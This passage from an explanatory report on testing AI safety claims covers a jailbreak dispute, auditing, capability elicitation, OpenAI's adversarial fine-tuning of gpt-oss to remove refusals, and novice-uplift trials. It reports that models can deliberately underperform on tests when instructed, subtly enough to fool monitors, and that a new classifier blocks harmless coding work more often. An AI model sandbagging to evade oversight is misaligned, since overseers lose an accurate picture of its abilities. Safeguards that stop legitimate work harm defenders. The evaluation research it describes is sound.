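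Several outside experts agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion. Kahn reported that month that about 100 security professionals had signed a letter calling for an end to the controls. They argued that defenders needed the best models. The signatories understood the subject, but those who wanted to use Fable 5 at work also stood to gain from its return.

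Anthropic had the most obvious interest in calling the jailbreak minor, since it wanted to sell its newest model and defend the safety claims it had made at launch. Amazon's interests were less clear. It is a major investor in Anthropic and offers the company's models through its cloud service, so it stood to lose from the withdrawal, which would usually make its finding more credible. But Amazon also sells cloud services to governments and may have wanted to keep their trust. Nolan reports that it was unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model. Any competitors of Anthropic among the other companies that called would have gained from the withdrawal.

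The administration risked blame if it ignored a warning and an attack followed. It was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, though Sacks denied any connection. An unnamed official reportedly objected to Moussouris as a "radical Democrat". A better reason for caution was that Anthropic had chosen the reviewer.

These interests do not settle who was right. The comparison with other models is more useful, because another laboratory that had Amazon's report could repeat it.

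Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though that figure is weak evidence of how well it would block an adapted version of the attack. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often, which partly supports Moussouris's warning that any attempt at a fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

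Anthropic reported that CAISI judged both the old and the new safeguards favourably. CAISI's judgement is more persuasive than Anthropic's own because CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which had imposed the controls. It would be more persuasive still if CAISI had published its tests itself.

After the episode, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Its initial proposal had four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can obtain it.

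Amazon's jailbreak would presumably score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work. It might score higher on ease of use, since Anthropic officials had called it relatively simple. People could still disagree about its overall severity unless the scale specifies how much each criterion counts. An agreed scale would at least make it harder for a company to choose a convenient definition after its model is jailbroken. But the companies drafting this scale also sell models that it will be used to judge.

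### Auditors that the companies hire

In September 2026, AI companies made voluntary commitments in an accord with the White House. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know exactly what the standards require.

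Outside auditors could help with several of the problems described here. They could ask whether a manager had stopped a test early, compare the red team's notes with the published report, and review the borderline cases. They would also be harder for a product manager to pressure than a junior employee.

But if a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has the same reason a contractor has to keep the customer happy. The company could replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, or limit the audit to areas where it expects to do well. The accord is voluntary, so the government may have no more power to enforce the companies' promises than the NRC had to enforce Wackenhut's.

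The nuclear exercises suggest that industry can pay for a test without making it worthless if someone else controls the important decisions. A government body such as CAISI could assign auditors to companies, pay the auditors from a common fund and repeat a sample of their tests. It could also receive each audit when the company does, before anyone could soften it. If companies insist on choosing their own auditors, they should at least have to publish the last audit by any auditor they dismiss.

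## Capability tests: expert elicitation and trials with novices

A developer can also argue that its model is safe because it cannot give dangerous help, even without safeguards. The evidence is a low score on a dangerous-capability test, which depends on the testers as much as a failed jailbreak does. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers prompted it badly, gave it poor tools or did not train it for the task.

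*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do applies only to one test set-up unless it describes the elicitation. It cites Apollo Research, which in 2024 described an "evals gap" in which models that failed a task at the first attempt and without tools often succeeded with better elicitation.

### How much elicitation changes a score

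UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measures this gap. AISI's staff spent two weeks improving a leading model's scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. The model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, with no change to the model itself. With the best scaffold, it reached a 25 per cent success rate using about 13 per cent of the text-processing budget it needed with an unimproved one.

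In software engineering, the gap was widest in late 2024, when the average success rate with the best scaffolds built by outsiders was almost 40 per cent higher than that of the leading model with a minimal scaffold. The gap has since narrowed. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds now matter less or the test had become too easy to show a difference.

If a developer treats a score of 50 per cent as the danger line and its model scores 43, a ten-point gain like the one AISI made in two weeks could turn that pass into a fail. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends treating capability scores as lower bounds and leaving a safety margin above them. AISI's gain came from one team in two weeks, and another team might gain more in six months, so it is hard to say how wide the margin should be. AISI says its own results may underestimate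 what models can do, partly because it often cannot train them further and does not always build a scaffold for the task.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that testers put in about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would. But it concedes that testers can always find a further improvement, so they have no clear stopping point. The EU's code of practice asks for elicitation that matches likely misusers, which raises the same difficulty. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out any given harmful capability.

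A model might also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test. AISI found that some models can do this when told to, subtly enough to fool automated monitors, but it had not seen any model do so unprompted. Further training offers some protection, because rewarding a model for success may bring out an ability that prompting alone did not reveal.

### OpenAI stands in for the strongest adversary

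OpenAI went unusually far with elicitation before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. The model was open-weight, so anyone could download its parameters and change them. Adversaries can cheaply train such a model to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer cannot withdraw it once people have copies. OpenAI therefore needed to know what a capable adversary could modify the model to do.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI's researchers played that adversary. They assumed the adversary had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Using the company's most effective training methods, they first trained the model until it almost never refused, then trained it to do as well as possible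 in biology and cybersecurity.

The first step mattered on one biology test, where the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer. After the harmful training, it beat the human experts' score of roughly 20 per cent, so the original zero greatly understated its ability.

Even so, the altered model was mostly weaker than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already judged below its "High" risk level. It scored slightly higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the rest. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the two models scored about the same on average.

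In cybersecurity the extra training hardly helped. Neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints, and the other methods the researchers tried added at most four percentage points each. They estimated that the altered model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75 per cent of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker working on a private copy of some software might manage that many tries, but one attacking a live system would probably set off alarms.

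OpenAI concluded that the release would add little risk, and went ahead. Its test is better evidence than most red teams can offer, since few adversaries could train a model as well as the company that built it. The comparison with rival open-weight models also tended to make gpt-oss look more dangerous, because the researchers gave only their own model the harmful training. The altered gpt-oss generally scored highest in biology, but on most tests some existing open-weight model was already about as good as the original gpt-oss.

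Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used limited training data and simple tools, and that they did not restore the dangerous knowledge OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training. OpenAI also had a reason to be satisfied with its effort, because it wanted to release the model.

Time is a bigger problem, because the pass has to hold for as long as people keep copies of the model. An adversary in 2027 can use training methods and data that nobody had in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues point out that if each new open-weight model adds only a little danger to what is already available, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any one of them failing this kind of test.

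### When ordinary volunteers are the right testers

Some people worry more about a beginner who could use AI to do work that used to require an expert than about a well-funded expert. Experts are poor testers of this risk because they ask precise questions and notice wrong answers. It makes more sense to recruit beginners and measure the "uplift", the extra success they have with AI. A randomised trial assigns access to the AI by chance, so the two groups should otherwise be much alike.

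*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a laboratory. In summer 2025, the non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks they worked alone on practical tasks modelled on work with viruses, in 39 sessions of four hours. One group of 77 could use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial mainly measured capability. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

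Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The AI group made somewhat better partial progress, getting further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers also analysed all the tasks together, which they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

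Most earlier public studies asked people to write plans or look up information, and the few that involved laboratory work were short or had at most ten participants. The effects are still much larger for work at a desk. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests with expert scores.

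*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post, reports success rates of about 5 per cent without AI and 17 per cent with it, so novices with AI still failed most of the time. In a separate AISI study, non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan (interval 2.8 to 7.9).

The results of a cybersecurity trial were closer to those of the laboratory trial. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that the research institute RAND tested 157 people for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI. They ranged from novices to people with technical skills. On three complete simulated attacks, the differences between people with and without AI were generally too small to rule out chance. On the easiest attack, AI raised the novices' completion rate by 18 percentage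 points and the technical participants' by 5. Almost nobody finished the harder ones, with or without AI.

Half of the people given AI in the RAND trial encountered refusals, so its result reflects both the limits of the models' abilities and the effect of their safeguards. The biology trial is the cleaner test of capability because its classifiers were off.

### Experts guessed badly about beginners

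In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the biology trial before they were known. They asked 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The table shows their median forecasts of how many novices would complete the three core tasks.

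| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the work best but their forecasts were the least accurate, though with only 17 of them the difference from the other forecasters could be chance. People who have done something for years easily forget how hard it was to learn, and a test pilot who has to judge an aircraft on behalf of less skilled pilots faces a similar problem. If Active Site had asked virologists for their opinion instead of running the trial, it would have got a confident but wrong answer about novices with and without AI.

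### What a null result shows

A null result, in which a trial finds no clear difference between its groups, does not establish that AI doesn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent in the trial's two groups. Far fewer people succeeded, so the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. If the true rate for people with only the internet is 6.6 per cent, the confidence interval is consistent with a true rate with AI of about 1.6 to 17 per cent.

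The result also applies to models that developers soon replaced. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that four new leading models came out during the trial. Participants could use some of these, but only in its last few weeks.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at SecureBio and RAND, went back to the trial's records to find out why AI had not helped more. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, they looked at a core task that required planning at a computer before any practical work. The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 people in the AI group had tried a plan that could work, though the original analysis had counted 56 as choosing the right materials. Only 12 completed the task, so the original count had suggested that most failed for lack of practical skill. The AI models had often given bad advice, and the researchers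 found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

If the 12 successes came from those 29 people, 41 per cent of those with a workable plan succeeded. If better advice had given a workable plan to all 60 people who requested materials, and they had succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task, twice the actual number. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who found a good plan despite bad advice may also have been better in the laboratory. But it shows how a trial with the same volunteers could find no effect for one year's models and a positive effect for the next year's.

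The volunteers also differ from the people they stand in for. They earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol, and they could not study the subject at home or ask anyone for help. The trial ended after eight weeks, whereas a malicious beginner might keep going for a year or find a friend with the right training. On the other hand, the volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain any materials and had no reason to fear the police. They also did not have to combine the separate tasks into a complete project. According to METR's account, nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI outside the laboratory.

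Skill at using AI is another difference. In the biology trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong, and heavier users were not clearly more successful. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models alone often scored higher than novices using them. A beginner who learned when to rely on the models might do much better than these volunteers. Some of the biology novices in that study had worked on testing or prompting AI models, which may be one reason they did so well.

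Despite these problems, the trial can improve an estimate of risk. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues needs a figure for a novice's chance of success after a given time, with and without AI. Without trials, that figure is largely a guess. The biology trial gives a rough figure for the first eight weeks, but any figure for a longer period is still a guess.

The forecasters treated the result as modest evidence. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The forecasters expected a repeat of the trial with 2026 models to find a success rate of about 7 per cent in the AI group. That forecast, made before Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis, now looks a little low.

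In its account, METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers use for each new model. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, and most of that cost would stay the same if participants had more models to use. The proposal makes sense for a model that the developer can still restrict if a trial goes badly, but it would not have helped with gpt-oss, which OpenAI could not have withdrawn after release.

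### Children who must fail and adults who must succeed

Medicine bottles have to keep children out and let adults in, and US regulators test the bottles directly on both groups. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) sets out the pass marks in its *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs*. The panel sizes and ages below come from CHPA (2025), a trade association for makers of non-prescription medicines.

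| | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 42 to 51 months | 50 to 70 years |
| Panel | Groups of 50, up to 200 children in all | 100 |
| Time | 10 minutes | 5 minutes to open a package, then 1 minute for a second one |
| Pass mark | At least 85% fail to open it in the first 5 minutes, and at least 80% in the full 10 | At least 90% open it and, if it recloses, close it properly |

The testers tell the children to open the package and let them use their teeth. According to Packaging World, a child who has not opened it after five minutes sees a demonstration and gets another five minutes. A developer gives a red team similar help when it explains its safeguards to them.

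Under the rule, a package can pass even if up to 40 children in a full panel of 200 open it, which is why Packaging World advises against calling such packaging "child-proof". The rule also accounts for the imprecision of small samples by having testers bring in another group when the first 50 children give an unclear result. If exactly 80 per cent of all children would fail to open a package, a panel of 50 would typically miss that figure by about 6 percentage points and a panel of 200 by about 3.

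If the children's test were the only one, a manufacturer could pass by making a bottle that nobody can open. Similarly, an AI developer can stop more jailbreaks by refusing more requests, as Anthropic did with its first classifiers. A comparable rule for AI would set one pass mark for tests with attackers and another for tests with honest users, and require the same version of the product to meet both.

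CPSC's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) replaced the adult panel, then aged 18 to 45, with people aged 50 to 70, who are more likely to struggle with a stiff cap. This is a better choice than aviation's "average skill", because younger people can almost always open a package that older people can. For AI, the equivalent would be to recruit honest users whose work looks suspicious, such as security researchers, and count how often the safeguards stop them.

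### Sampling a population and standing in for it

The child-resistant packaging test takes its panel from the two populations it is about, the children the bottle must keep out and the adults who must be able to open it. If the panel is chosen fairly, ordinary statistics show how far the results might be off, and nobody has to argue separately that the testers' abilities match those of the people they stand in for.

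OpenAI's researchers stood in for adversaries but were not adversaries themselves. However many tests they ran, their result applies to adversaries only if the researchers were at least as capable, and no statistical formula can establish that. Adding a hundred more OpenAI researchers would help only if they brought new skills or ideas, whereas a panel of children becomes more informative as it gets larger.

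The volunteers in the biology trial were a sample of beginners, though only from around Boston and mostly students, and they stood in for beginners who intend harm. The trial is good evidence about the skill of such people but poor evidence about their persistence. A larger trial would narrow the confidence interval but would not improve the evidence about persistence.

Sampling works for children because they are easy to find, their parents can give consent, and a child who opens a test package harms no one. One year's four-year-olds are also much like the next year's. Line pilots are nearly as easy to sample, since airlines know who they are and most would be glad to help, so aviation regulators could sample them far more often than they do.

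Nobody can draw a sample of serious adversaries. They would not answer an advertisement, and a developer could not safely give them an unprotected model if they did. Future adversaries will also use tools that nobody has built yet. Even a perfect sample might miss the attacker who matters most, since a hundred typical attackers reveal little about the best one in ten thousand.

METR also says that trials with experts will be harder to run than trials with novices, because expert teams are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define. Developers will therefore have to keep using stand-ins for skilled adversaries. After release, they can also study real adversaries through the accounts they ban for misuse, but this covers only people who got caught.
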